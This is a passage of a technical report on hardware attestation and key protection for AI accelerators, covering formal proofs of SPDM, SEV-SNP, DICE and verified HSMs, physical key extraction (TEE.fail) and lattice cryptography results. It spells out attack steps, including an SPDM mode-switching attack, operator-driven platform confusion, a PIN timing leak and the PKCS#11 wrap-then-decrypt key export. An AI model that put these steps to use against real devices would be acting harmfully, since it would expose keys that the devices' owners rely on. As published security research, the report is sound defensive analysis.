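The key exchange uses the Diffie-Hellman method, shown here with small numbers. Both sides calculate powers of 2 and keep the remainder after dividing by 101. The requester picks the secret 7 and sends 27, the remainder of 2^7. The device picks the secret 11 and sends 28, the remainder of 2^11. The requester then raises 28 to the power 7, the device raises 27 to the power 11, and both get a remainder of 61. An eavesdropper who saw 27 and 28 could find 61 by trying every possible secret, but the numbers used in practice are far too large for that. The device also signs the transcript so that nobody can replace its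 number with another.

An H100 and its driver establish a shared secret before the GPU's resource manager starts. They derive 44 keys for different channels from this secret, so a flaw in how they establish it would expose all the traffic between them.

By default, only the device proves its identity in SPDM, although it can require the requester to do the same. SPDM also has two modes that need no certificates. In one, the two sides already have each other's public keys. In the other, they share a secret symmetric key, usually installed during manufacture, and each side proves its identity by showing that it has this key.

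### Separate proofs for each mode

Before 2023, the only public security analysis of SPDM was a three-page section of a DMTF white paper. In *Formal Analysis of SPDM*, published that year, Cremers, Dax and Naska modelled version 1.2.1 in Tamarin. They found that the protocol could pass through more complicated sequences of states than TLS 1.3, which protects much of the web's traffic. SPDM was too large to analyse in one piece, so they built four models, one for device attestation and one for each mode of key exchange.

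The proofs established the main properties of all four parts of the protocol. A requester that accepts signed measurements has received what the device sent, and an attacker cannot learn the secret from any key exchange. These were the first substantial security results for the protocol. But they covered each part separately, and a real device may support all the modes at once.

### An attack that switches modes

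The same researchers combined the parts in *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* (2024). The combined model has 71 rules, compared with 22 to 41 in each earlier one. They expected it to be secure but hard to prove. Instead, Tamarin found an attack on the pre-shared key mode by someone who knows no keys at all:

1. The attacker starts a session in certificate mode. The device does not ask who the attacker is, and the two agree on a secret in the normal way.
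2. The attacker then sends the closing message of the pre-shared key mode. This contains a check value, which the attacker computes from the secret.
3. The device verifies the check value with the session key it has stored. That key comes from the same secret, so the value is correct.
4. The device now treats the attacker as a partner that knows the pre-shared key.

The flaw is that the check value proves identity only in pre-shared key mode, where a party needs the right key to compute it. In certificate mode, the same value only confirms that both sides saw the same messages.

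Cremers and colleagues carried out the attack on the DMTF's reference software and found that a Rust version was also vulnerable. The DMTF registered the flaw in the public vulnerability database with a critical severity score of 9.0 out of 10.

The attack matters less for attestation than its score suggests. It lets an impostor pass as a trusted host, but a customer checking a GPU worries about an impostor passing as a trusted device. The attack also works only on a device that supports both modes, and outsiders cannot check whether NVIDIA's GPUs do.

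To fix the flaw, the device only has to remember which mode a session started in and reject the closing message of any other mode. After adding this check to their model, Cremers and colleagues proved all the main properties of the combined protocol, including the integrity of measurements. The computation took under three hours, and the whole project took three to four person-months. The DMTF released a patch about two months after receiving their report and added the check to the standard.

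The repaired protocol's guarantees still have conditions. The model lets an attacker obtain false certificates in the name of honest devices, and in certificate mode the session is secret only if both parties' certificates are genuine. A relying party must therefore trust whoever issues the certificates, which for a GPU is NVIDIA. SPDM also lets vendors add their own requests, which a proof about the standard cannot cover. Cremers and colleagues warn that one badly designed addition could break most of the guarantees.

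#### Why the earlier proofs missed it

In the 2023 model of certificate mode, the device had no rule for receiving a closing message from the pre-shared key mode, so Tamarin could not check attacks that use that message. The theorem is still true, but it describes a device that supports only certificate mode.

General theorems exist for combining separate proofs, but they typically require the parts to keep their keys and data apart, and SPDM's modes share both. TLS 1.3, from which SPDM takes many of its design ideas, gives each key purpose a different label, so a value from one context is useless in another. Cremers and colleagues recommend that SPDM do the same.

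Even a combined model could have missed the attack. Some tools encourage researchers to model each participant as a sequence of steps, such as "receive the opening message, then receive the closing message". A device modeled this way would never accept a closing message out of order. Cremers and colleagues instead wrote a separate rule for each step and applied only the conditions in the standard, which did not define the permitted sequences. The migration attack on Intel's TDX Module used a similar gap by calling a function for building new virtual machines while an import was still in progress.

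### Which machine produced the report

A customer who uses a GPU for confidential computing also relies on an attestation from the CPU. On AMD CPUs, this comes from SEV-SNP, the equivalent of Intel TDX. According to the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), each attestation report combines a measurement of what the virtual machine loaded at launch with data that the virtual machine chooses, such as a verifier's random challenge. The report also contains the chip's identifier and firmware version.

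In *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface*, Paradžik, Derek and Horvat (2024) modelled SEV-SNP in Tamarin from AMD's specification, consulting AMD's published firmware code where the specification was unclear. They proved all but five of the 42 security properties they tested.

The five failures have the same cause. A virtual machine requests its report through encrypted messages to the security firmware, but nothing in these messages ties them to a particular computer. This matters when the operator can migrate the virtual machine:

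1. The virtual machine, running on computer A, asks for a report.
2. The operator holds back the request and moves the virtual machine to computer B.
3. The operator delivers the request to B's firmware, which signs a report with B's chip identifier.

The customer would conclude that the virtual machine was on B when it made the request, but it was on A. Paradžik and colleagues call this platform confusion. They could still prove a weaker property, that a genuine virtual machine on some computer requested the report.

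Even without holding back messages, an operator could run the virtual machine on a computer with old, vulnerable firmware and move it briefly to an up-to-date one whenever a report was due. Each report would be correct when signed but misleading about the rest of the day. Tamarin could prove that this does not happen if migration is possible only between computers with the same firmware version. AMD's specification makes a component called the migration agent responsible for the migration policy but does not define the policy. Paradžik and colleagues proposed that AMD add this.

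The researchers did not try the attacks on real hardware, which would have required writing a hypervisor that could migrate these virtual machines, since no open-source one existed. They do not claim that deployed systems are at risk. A simple precaution for customers is to check that the migration policy in the attestation report forbids migration, because the corresponding properties all held for virtual machines that may not migrate. An export-control authority should not treat a chip identifier as proof of where work took place unless the attestation report also rules out migration.

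Sardar, Fossati and colleagues studied Intel TDX and Arm's CCA in *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms*. Earlier work had modelled only the attestation protocol, and they added key provisioning and system initialisation. With initialisation included, the integrity, freshness and secrecy properties failed for Intel's claimed "trusted computing base", the set of components that customers must trust. Customers must therefore trust more than Intel claimed, or Intel must change the design. A team from Intel has since adopted the models for further analysis.

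SPDM, SEV-SNP and TDX each looked secure in a small model but less secure in a larger one that added more modes, migration or an extra phase. Anyone relying on a protocol proof therefore needs to know which features of the product the model leaves out.

### Keys that do not stay secret

All these proofs assume that the device's signing key stays secret. The SEV-SNP attestation theorem explicitly lists the cases in which its guarantee fails, including those where an attacker has obtained the chip's own secret, AMD's signing key or AMD's root key.

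The assumption failed for current server processors in October 2025, when Chuang, Seto and colleagues used physical access to a server to extract attestation keys from Intel CPUs that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date (*TEE.fail*). They could then sign any report without running anything in a protected environment. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, describes a forged report that passed at Intel's highest trust level even though its measurements were nonsense.

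The equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price of this kind of attack at around $170,000. On AMD processors, the researchers extracted an application's signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine. This breaks the confidentiality that SEV-SNP is meant to provide, but it is not the same as extracting AMD's attestation key.

They also passed NVIDIA's attestation without a GPU's key while running AI workloads with no protection. They did this by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer. NVIDIA's reports are not bound to a specific virtual machine (Goodin, 2025, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*).

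This gap does little harm as long as the CPU's attestation is sound. The customer first verifies the software in the virtual machine, and that software then checks the GPU and encrypts what it sends there. If the CPU's report is forged, the trustworthy software may not exist, and nothing else connects the GPU's report to the computer doing the work.

None of this refutes a theorem. Each finding affects a different one of a proof's three inputs:

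| Finding | Part affected | Why the theorem is still true |
|---|---|---|
| Attack across SPDM modes | The model, which had only one mode | It holds for a device with only that mode |
| Extraction of Intel's attestation keys | The assumption that keys stay secret | It promises nothing once a key is exposed |
| GPU report from another computer | The specification, which is weaker than customers need | A genuine GPU did report those measurements |

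Researchers fixed the SPDM flaw with a better model, one extra check and a new proof. A new proof can't make an exposed key secret again, and Intel can revoke the key only after it finds out that someone has extracted it.

### What the vendors replied

In its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel maintains that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. Intel did not assign the attack a vulnerability number, according to the forum post. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not fix the weakness in current CPUs with an update. A spokesman told Goodin that fuller protection would make servers significantly more expensive to run.

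AMD took the same position. According to The Hacker News (2025), AMD has no plans to provide mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

NVIDIA was less direct. It told Goodin that physical controls, together with "trust controls such as those provided by Intel TDX", reduce the risk to GPUs, and it promised more details after the research was published. This is a weak answer to an attack that extracts TDX's attestation keys, because without TDX only the physical controls are left.

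Physical controls may be enough for customers of a large cloud company. Such companies guard their buildings closely, and an employee would have to tamper with a server without anyone noticing. But customers cannot check these controls remotely. Daniel Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers, told Goodin that a user has no way to tell whether a server is in a reputable facility or "an attacker's basement".

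### Tying the GPU to the virtual machine

One way to connect the two attestations is to put one inside the other. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* describes a system that embeds the GPU's report in the part of the Intel report reserved for the virtual machine's own data. That field holds 64 bytes, enough for a hash of a longer document. Intel's signature then covers both:

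sign(<VM measurement, H(GPU report)>, CPU key)

Nesting the reports stops an operator from pairing a genuine virtual machine's report with one from an unrelated GPU, provided that the software in the virtual machine includes the right report. Someone with an extracted CPU key can still do so, because they can sign any pair, and TEE.fail showed that such keys can be extracted.

Engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA are working on a common format for combined attestation results. Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, propose that a verifier issue one result covering the CPU, the virtual machine and its GPUs. An optional field records whether all the parts are "provably bound to each other" (true, false or unknown). Another field records the purpose for which the GPU's report was made, so a relying party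 can refuse a report made for another purpose. This second field resembles the labels Cremers and colleagues recommended for keys.

The July 2026 draft is unfinished and covers only TDX virtual machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud. It defines how a verifier should report a binding, but not how the hardware should create one. Kostal and colleagues also assume that nobody attaches another GPU after the check and that GPUs do not share confidential data directly with each other. Large training jobs would often break the second assumption because they spread one model across many GPUs.

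Existing attestation services may not prove that a GPU is attached to a particular virtual machine. Intel's documentation for its service describes collecting independent evidence from the virtual machine and the GPU, then forwarding the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA for verification. Two valid reports obtained this way do not by themselves show that the two are connected.

In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) try to establish where the computer is. They combine a virtual machine's attestation with evidence from the host computer's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security component, aiming to show that both come from the same machine in a known data centre. In their formal treatment, this prevents an operator from relaying reports from elsewhere or mixing evidence from several machines. Chuang and colleagues mention the stricter option of accepting only particular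 CPUs that the customer knows are in secure places.

Both approaches restore the missing assumption, but they rely on the data centre's operator to keep attackers away from the hardware. A bank renting GPUs from a large cloud company can probably accept that, but a government checking on a foreign data centre cannot, because the operator is the party it is checking. The government would need its own physical safeguards, such as inspections or tamper-evident enclosures, before it could put much trust in a signed report from that site.

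## Proving the devices and code that hold keys

Signing keys can leak through bugs as well as through physical attacks such as TEE.fail. A program might copy the key into the wrong buffer, or a circuit might take slightly longer when a certain bit of the key is 1. Proofs can rule out many of these bugs, most completely when a small device with few functions holds the key.

### Deriving keys from code

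The measurement registers described earlier record what a chip loaded, and a separate key signs that record. In the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, the keys themselves depend on what the chip loaded. DICE suits cheap devices with no room for a separate security chip, but Caliptra uses it too.

Each device receives a unique device secret (UDS) in the factory, with a strength of at least 256 bits. Tao, Rastogi and colleagues (2021), in *DICE*, describe what then happens at every start:

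1. The DICE engine, normally part of the boot ROM, copies the next layer of firmware (L0) into memory and checks its signature.
2. It combines the UDS with a hash of L0 to produce a new secret, the compound device identifier (CDI).
3. It locks the UDS until the next reset and erases any copies.
4. It starts the copy of L0 that it checked and passes on the CDI.

The formula for the second step is

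CDI = HMAC(UDS, Hash(L0))

HMAC is a hash that also takes a secret key, here the UDS. Nobody knows a way to work back from the CDI to the UDS. L0 then uses a similar one-way function (KDF) to derive two pairs of public and private keys:

DeviceID = KDF(CDI)

Alias = KDF(CDI, Hash(L1))

L1 is the firmware layer after L0. The manufacturer certifies the DeviceID public key, L0 certifies the alias key with the DeviceID private key, and L1 signs attestations with the alias key.

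The toy hash from the first section can stand in for HMAC. A chip whose UDS is 42 appends 08, the measurement of the genuine image, and gets a CDI of H(4208) = 87. With the altered image, whose measurement is 74, the same chip gets 96. A second chip, whose UDS is 17, gets 90 from the genuine image. Altered firmware therefore can't sign with the genuine firmware's keys, because the chip doesn't derive those keys from the altered image.

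The drawback is that fixing a bug in L0 changes the DeviceID key and invalidates the manufacturer's certificate, so the manufacturer may have to recall devices to issue new ones. Manufacturers therefore have good reason to get L0 right before shipping it.

Tao and colleagues wrote a verified version, DICE⋆, in a proof-oriented language that a tool translates into C. They proved that the code has no memory errors and that, when the DICE engine finishes, the CDI has the specified value and the UDS is locked. To exclude timing leaks, they gave secret bytes a special type that the program cannot use to choose a branch or a memory address, so an attacker who saw every branch and address would learn nothing about the secrets.

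L0 writes a certificate that contains the hash of L1. If two different certificates could have the same bytes, an attacker might load malicious firmware and get a certificate that could also be read as one for the genuine firmware. Tao and colleagues also proved that their encoding never gives two different certificates the same bytes. To keep the task manageable, they covered only the parts of the X.509 certificate format that DICE needs.

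DICE⋆ ran in the boot firmware of an STM32H753ZI, a small commercial microcontroller. It had little or no effect on firmware size or boot time compared with a handwritten, unverified C version.

The proof assumes that the short, chip-specific routines that read the UDS, lock it and clear the stack work correctly. Its memory model cannot express clearing the stack, so someone has to check by hand that this step comes last. The proof does not cover glitching, attacks with electron microscopes or leaks in the factory, and it assumes that the manufacturer certifies only genuine devices.

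The formal specification also differs slightly from the formula above because it hashes the UDS before using it as the HMAC key. This is probably harmless, but a device with a 32-byte UDS that followed the formula exactly would derive a different CDI. No proof tool would detect the difference, because it has only the formal version.

The timing guarantee also depends on the processor. DICE⋆ takes its cryptography from HACL⋆, a verified library whose proofs assume that multiplication time does not depend on the numbers being multiplied. *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems*, by Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, points out that this assumption is false on the ARM Cortex-M3, a common processor. Code with a valid constant-time proof could therefore leak its key on that processor. A proof has to cover the processor's circuit as well as the code to rule out such leaks.

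### Leaking no more than the specification allows

A hardware security module (HSM) is a device that stores keys and uses them on request without revealing them. Certificate authorities keep their signing keys in HSMs, and Apple, Google and WhatsApp use them to protect the keys to customers' backups. The main threat is an attacker who takes over the host computer and can then send the HSM any request.

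Athalye (2024), in *Formally Verifying Secure and Leakage-Free Systems*, uses a backup device as an example. It releases a secret to anyone who knows a PIN, and it stops responding to guesses after ten failures. In simplified form:

```
unlock(guess):
  if failures == 10:  return "no"
  if guess == pin:    failures = 0;  return secret
  failures = failures + 1;  return "no"
```

Suppose the PIN is 4831 and the device compares digits from left to right, stopping at the first mismatch, as the standard C function for comparing strings does. A response takes 100 clock cycles plus 5 for each digit compared.

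| Guess | Digits compared | Response | Time in cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3000 | 1 | no | 105 |
| 4000 | 2 | no | 110 |
| 4800 | 3 | no | 115 |

The jump from 105 to 110 reveals the first digit. The attacker can try 0000, 1000, 2000 and so on until the time increases, then do the same with the second digit. Each wrong guess rules out one value of one digit, so the number of wrong guesses is the sum of the PIN's digits. For 4831 it is 16, and the maximum is 36, for 9999.

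The limit on guesses now gives much less protection. Ten guesses are enough for any PIN whose digits add up to 9 or less, which is true of 715 of the 10,000 possible PINs, so the attacker's chance of success rises from 0.1 per cent to about 7 per cent. A patient attacker can do better, because the count goes back to zero whenever the owner enters the right PIN. By making nine guesses between the owner's visits, the attacker has to wait for at most four visits, compared with up to 1,111 without the timing leak.

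Functional correctness does not exclude this leak. Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2022), in *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement*, introduced a definition that does. It involves a simulator, which they call an emulator. The emulator can call the specified operations, here only "unlock", but it cannot see the device's secrets. The device meets the definition if a single emulator can reproduce the signals on its output wires at every clock cycle, whatever the secrets are and whatever the attacker sends:

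there is an E such that, for every secret state s and input x, Wires(Device(s), x) = Wires(E using Spec(s), x)

If such an emulator exists, the wires cannot tell an attacker anything that calls to the specified operations would not.

The leaky device fails because its response time depends on the PIN. Given the guess 4000, it responds after 110 cycles if the PIN is 4831 and after 105 if the PIN is 7215. The emulator calls "unlock" and gets "no" in both cases, so it cannot determine which time to reproduce. If the device always compares all four digits, every response takes 120 cycles, and the emulator can wait that long.

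By itself, this condition would also accept a device that never responded. The full definition therefore adds a "driver", which describes how a well-behaved host sends requests and reads responses. A host that uses the driver must get the results in the specification.

The definition also excludes leaks other than timing. Athalye lists leftover memory in the unused bytes of a response, and a device that responds before it has saved the new failure count. The iPhone 5s had the second bug. An attacker who cut the power at the right moment could see that a guess was wrong without using up an attempt.

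### From specification to circuit

Athalye and colleagues built a framework called Knox and used it to verify three simple HSMs. One generates the six-digit codes people use to log in. It has 2,950 lines of circuit design and 360 lines of C and assembly, and its specification is 10 lines long, not counting the definition of the standard algorithm. Knox compared the specification directly with the circuit, and the solver could not handle that comparison when the firmware did public-key cryptography.

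Parfait, the successor described by Athalye and colleagues in 2024, divides the proof into steps between five levels: the specification, a program in a proof-oriented language, C code, assembly code and the complete circuit with its firmware. If each level leaks no more than the one above it, the circuit leaks no more than the specification. The developers could reuse HACL⋆ for the cryptography and existing verified compilers for the middle steps.

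The last step, from assembly to circuit, is the hardest, because computing a single signature takes tens of millions of clock cycles. Parfait runs the two levels side by side and repeatedly proves that their registers and memory agree, so each proof covers a short stretch of execution. Comparing only the final results would produce formulas too large for a solver.

Athalye and colleagues verified four HSMs with Parfait. One makes signatures for a certificate authority. It has 2,300 lines of code, 13,500 lines of circuit design, and a 40-line specification. It runs on the Ibex core. The Ibex proofs described in an earlier section left out timing. Parfait's theorem includes it, but only for the firmware in that device's ROM. After verifying the applications on Ibex, the developers needed only two more hours to verify one of them on a different RISC-V core.

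Because the specification is short, an outsider who distrusts the developers can read its 40 lines and see that no operation returns the signing key. The outsider must also check the driver and accept some connections between the tools that the researchers argued only on paper, without a proof checker. The compiler from the proof-oriented language to C also has only a paper proof.

Commercial HSMs are still well beyond this method. Some use fast Intel or AMD processors that reorder instructions, which Parfait cannot handle. Commercial devices also offer dozens of general-purpose operations, while each research device does one job. The proofs treat the device as digital, so they exclude leaks through power use, heat and radio emissions, and they do not cover an attacker who opens the case. A small security processor inside a larger chip is probably a more realistic candidate than a network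 HSM, since it can have a simple core and a short list of tasks.

### Random numbers

The signing device needs a fresh secret number for each signature, and anyone who saw two signatures made with the same number could calculate the signing key. Parfait's device computes this number from a counter and a second secret key, which the host supplies when it sets up the device. Most commercial HSMs instead contain a hardware random number generator, which requires a different definition.

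*Verifying Hardware Security Modules With True Random Number Generators* (Zhao, 2024) explains the problem with the obvious way to specify a random key, which is to allow any value. A device that always generated 0 would meet that specification, as would one that used the same "random" number every time.

Zhao solves this by modelling the generator as a separate component that supplies one bit per clock cycle. The device and the specification receive the same bits, and their behaviour must match for every possible sequence. Suppose a specification makes the key from the next three bits. If the generator produces 1, 0, 1, the key must be 5. A device that always sets the key to 0 fails on this sequence, and one that reuses an earlier number fails on most sequences.

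Zhao built a tool called Karatroc to prove this property and used it to verify two devices, one a toy generator of random bytes and the other a password hasher with a 160-bit secret. The proofs were not much longer or slower than similar proofs for devices without randomness. They assume that the random number generator delivers numbers at a fixed rate, but some products take a variable time for each number. Zhao also began work on that case.

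None of this shows that the bits are random. The theorem holds for every sequence, so a device whose generator broke and produced only zeros would still satisfy it, even though anyone could guess the device's key. Real generators rely on physical processes such as radioactive decay or oscillator jitter, and judging whether a particular circuit is unpredictable requires physics and measurement.

A statistical test would catch a random number generator stuck at zero, but not a vendor who replaced the physical source with a good cipher and kept a copy of the cipher's key. The output would look random to everyone else, but the vendor could reproduce every key the device ever made. The same applies to the UDS in a DICE chip if the chip generates it.

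### Rules for using keys

An HSM can follow its specification exactly and still leak its keys if the specification is flawed. The best-known example is PKCS#11, the most widely used standard interface for HSMs. It lets the owner mark a key as "sensitive", which means no operation may return it in readable form. An HSM can still export a sensitive key for backup or sharing between devices by encrypting it under another key, which the standard calls wrapping.

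Focardi and Luccio (2021), in *A Formally Verified Configuration for Hardware Security Modules in the Cloud*, describe an attack that Jolyon Clulow discovered about two decades ago:

1. The attacker creates a key B that has permission both to wrap keys and to decrypt data.
2. The attacker asks the HSM to wrap the sensitive key A under B, and receives A in encrypted form.
3. The attacker sends this back as ordinary data to decrypt with B, and the HSM returns A in the clear.

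Every call in this attack does what the PKCS#11 standard specifies. A device with a perfect Parfait-style proof against that standard would still allow the attack, because an emulator could make the same calls.

Version 3.0 of the standard, the latest when Focardi and Luccio wrote, did not mention the attack, but it did include a partial defence. The owner can mark a sensitive key so that the HSM will wrap it only under a "trusted" key, and only a special user, the security officer, can mark keys as trusted. This protection is optional, and the standard gave no guidance on how to create and manage trusted keys.

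Some companies avoid the problem by switching off wrapping or by using their own interface. Neither works well for HSMs that customers rent from a cloud provider, which have to support the standard so that existing applications will run. Focardi and Luccio therefore left the interface alone and divided the users into three roles:

| Role | Who uses it | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Normal user | Everyday applications | Everything in the interface, but any of its sensitive keys that need wrapping must require a trusted key |
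| Key manager | Staff or special management software | Create the keys that will become trusted |
| Security officer | Staff or special management software | Mark keys as trusted, but only those that a key manager created |

The key manager must follow strict rules, each of which blocks a particular attack. A trusted key must never decrypt data, or Clulow's attack would work again. It must never encrypt data either, because an attacker could use it to encrypt a known key and then import that key into the HSM as if it were genuine. No one may wrap a trusted key under another key, because an attacker might then re-import it with different permissions.

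Focardi and Luccio modelled the core of PKCS#11 in Tamarin, the tool that found the flaw in SPDM. In the model, the attacker controls an application and can make any call that a normal user can. Tamarin proved automatically that the attacker never obtains a protected key, for any number of users, keys and sessions. Focardi and Luccio also showed how to apply the rules to Amazon's CloudHSM, which lets one user own a key while others only use it.

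The theorem assumes that the HSM enforces permissions correctly, that key managers and the security officer obey the rules, and that nobody steals their credentials. It covers only part of the interface, mainly encryption with shared secret keys. Protecting a vendor's signing key also requires controlling who can order the HSM to sign, because a thief who can do that does not need to extract the key.

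### Apple's proofs of cryptographic code

Some code has to compute the signature, whatever holds the key. Apple uses a single library, corecrypto, for this on more than 2.5 billion active devices. Apple's *A blueprint for formal verification of Apple corecrypto* (2026) describes proofs for two new algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA makes signatures. The US standards agency NIST has published standards for both.

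The proofs connect the code to the standards through several translations. The engineers rewrote the C code by hand in Cryptol, a language for describing cryptography, and a tool checked that the two versions agree. A second tool translated the Cryptol into the language of Isabelle, a proof assistant. The engineers also translated the standards into Isabelle by hand, then proved that the result is equivalent to the translated Cryptol, which took more than 50,000 proof steps. Some routines are in assembly language for speed, and the engineers proved each one equivalent to the C routine it replaces.

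As with the TDX Module, checking each routine separately was not enough, because one routine might pass the next a number too large for it to handle. For example, ML-KEM does arithmetic on remainders after division by 3,329, which are at most 3,328. To save time, a programmer might add up ten of them before taking the remainder again. The total can reach 33,280, but a signed 16-bit integer can hold at most 32,767, so a larger total wraps round to a negative number. Random inputs would trigger this roughly once in 440 trillion trials.

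Apple found a fault of this general type in an early version of its ML-DSA code. Because of a missing step, a number could in rare cases go outside its expected range and corrupt the result. Apple says conventional tests would not have caught the fault. Its engineers also found an error in someone else's published proof and fixed it for the parameters Apple uses.

The guarantee is functional correctness, the second of the four claims in the first section. Apple relied on testing and simulation to look for information leaks. Because of a limitation in one tool, the ML-DSA proof does not cover every message length, and Apple tested the remaining lengths. The proofs also assume that the compiler is correct. A compiler can introduce timing leaks even when its output gives the right answers, and Athalye cites a case where the Clang compiler did this to Kyber, the design behind ML-KEM.

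Outsiders can examine Apple's work, unlike NVIDIA's SPARK proofs. In May 2026 Apple published the source code, the proofs and the translation tool, though some parts are under a licence that permits only evaluation. An expert who distrusts Apple can rerun the proofs and compare the Isabelle version of each standard with the original. Neither check shows whether a given device runs the published code.

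### Assumptions about hard problems

A proof that code implements ML-DSA correctly does not show that nobody can forge an ML-DSA signature. The difficulty of forgery depends on lattice problems being hard to solve. In a typical lattice problem, the attacker has to find the unknowns in a large set of linear equations, each with a small random error. School algebra would be enough if there were no errors, but nobody knows a practical method that can handle them. Nobody has proved that no such method exists.

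Estimates of how hard a scheme is to break can change suddenly. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack on HAWK, a lattice signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard but no product was using. According to CyberScoop, the attack halved the effective strength of HAWK's keys, so they would have to be twice as long to give the same security.

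On 30 November, Anthropic then published a more general result, a new quantum algorithm for structured lattices. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use these lattices, which contain repeating patterns that make cryptography faster. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the clearest account of the consequences. It was written by a group of cryptographers who had seen most of the work two weeks before Anthropic published it.

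In these schemes, n is the size of each structured block and k determines the number of blocks. For a fixed k, the new algorithm takes about n^(c log n) steps, where c is a constant that depends on k. Taking c as 1 and using logarithms to base 2 shows how slowly this grows:

| Block size n | Attack that takes 2^n steps | Attack that takes n^(log n) steps |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 | 2^64 |
| 512 | 2^512 | 2^81 |

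Doubling the block size squares the work required for the first attack but adds much less to the work required for the second. Designers can therefore no longer count on larger blocks for the extra protection they expected against quantum computers.

The attack would take far more than 2^64 operations, because the true exponent is much larger. CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA this way. Older attacks need far less computation and are already infeasible. The standards also keep n at 256 and increase k for greater security, so they do not depend on the kind of scaling that the attack undermines. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on the main lattice schemes.

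NIST (2026) assessed the results and said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises people who already use the standards to do nothing for now, although the standards' strength needs a fresh assessment. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, but it is unclear whether the improvements will matter at the sizes in use. CIRG recommends the highest security level an application can support, and systems in which engineers can quickly replace one scheme with another.

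This last piece of advice is hard to follow in a boot ROM. A chip that checks its first firmware with ML-DSA will do so for the rest of its life. CIRG also encourages combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, which suits chips better. The boot ROM could require two signatures, one of them from a scheme that relies only on hash functions:

Runs(b) ⇒ Valid₁(key₁, b) and Valid₂(key₂, b)

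An attacker would then have to break both schemes to forge firmware.

Older signature schemes may be at more immediate risk. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results and do not affect NIST's new standards. US agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), but the National Security Agency told operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their move to the new standards. The agency did not specify which schemes were affected, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

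*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who guesses from the wording of the official advice that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, while RSA and a larger curve might be safe for a while. If he is right, this affects Parfait's signing device, which uses the 256-bit curve P-256. The device would still leak nothing beyond its specification, but an attacker might be able to calculate the signing key from the public key.

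The H100 checks its firmware loader with 3,072-bit RSA. If someone found a practical way to forge RSA signatures, even a perfectly verified loader check would accept the forgeries, because they would satisfy the same equations as genuine signatures. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027. Companies can switch standards in software, but a boot ROM that can check only RSA signatures will keep accepting them for as long as the chip is in use.

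## The vendor's keys: factory, signing office and verification service

A signature check accepts any firmware with a valid signature, including firmware that a thief signed with a stolen key or that an employee signed without permission. Better algorithms can't prevent this, because the risk depends on how the vendor creates, stores and uses its keys, mostly in places that a relying party never sees.

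Two kinds of key matter most: each chip's identity key and the vendor's firmware signing key, which authorises code for every chip that accepts it. Companies typically handle them like this:

| | Identity key | Firmware signing key |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | In the chip, or in factory equipment that writes it into the chip | In an HSM, in front of witnesses |
| Storage | Fuses or other permanent memory | HSMs in a guarded building |
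| Use | At every start | At every firmware release |
| Backup | None needed, because a replacement chip gets a new key | Encrypted copies at a second site |
| Rotation | Impossible for the root secret, though keys derived from it can change with the firmware | Possible only if the chip already recognises another key |
| Revocation | The vendor's server reports the chip's certificate as revoked | The chip burns a fuse that disables the key, if it has one |
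| What a thief could do | Impersonate that chip | Run any code on every chip that accepts the key |

### Keys from inside and outside the chip

Provisioning is the stage of manufacture that gives a chip its identity key and a certificate. With injection, an HSM at the factory generates a random key and the test equipment writes it into the chip's fuses. With on-chip generation, the chip produces the key itself and sends out only the public half. In both cases, a vendor-run authority then certifies the public key.

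An injected key exists outside the chip for a time, in the HSM, in the test equipment and perhaps in a database. A copy taken from any of these places works as well as the original. In the previous section, a toy chip derived the value 87 from its device secret, 42, and its genuine firmware. Anyone who has the secret and a copy of the firmware can also calculate 87, and then sign reports without the chip.

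On-chip generation avoids these copies, provided that no test command can read the key back. However, it makes the key only as good as the chip's own method of generating it. In 2017, Nemec, Sys and colleagues found a flaw called ROCA in a library from the chipmaker Infineon, which generated RSA keys inside smart cards and security chips. An RSA public key N is the product of two secret primes, which should be unpredictable. To save time, the library constructed each prime in this form:

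p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

M is a fixed product of small primes, so only k and a were random. This left so few possibilities that the researchers could calculate the private key from the public one. They estimated the cost at under $100 for a 1,024-bit key and $20,000 to $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key.

The fault is visible in the public key. Dividing 65537 by 11 leaves a remainder of 10, and dividing any power of 10 by 11 leaves 1 or 10. Every N from the library therefore leaves 1 or 10, whereas an ordinary key can leave anything from 1 to 10. Dividing by 37 gives one of three remainders for the library's keys and one of 36 for ordinary keys. About one ordinary key in 60 passes both tests, and testing a few more small primes makes a false match very unlikely.

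Some of the affected products had Common Criteria and FIPS certificates, but certification had not established that their keys were hard to guess. The flaw left Estonia with about 750,000 vulnerable identity cards. Outsiders found it by studying large numbers of public keys. A buyer of AI chips could ask for a similar sample of public keys to test, although the test would reveal only patterns that somebody thinks to look for.

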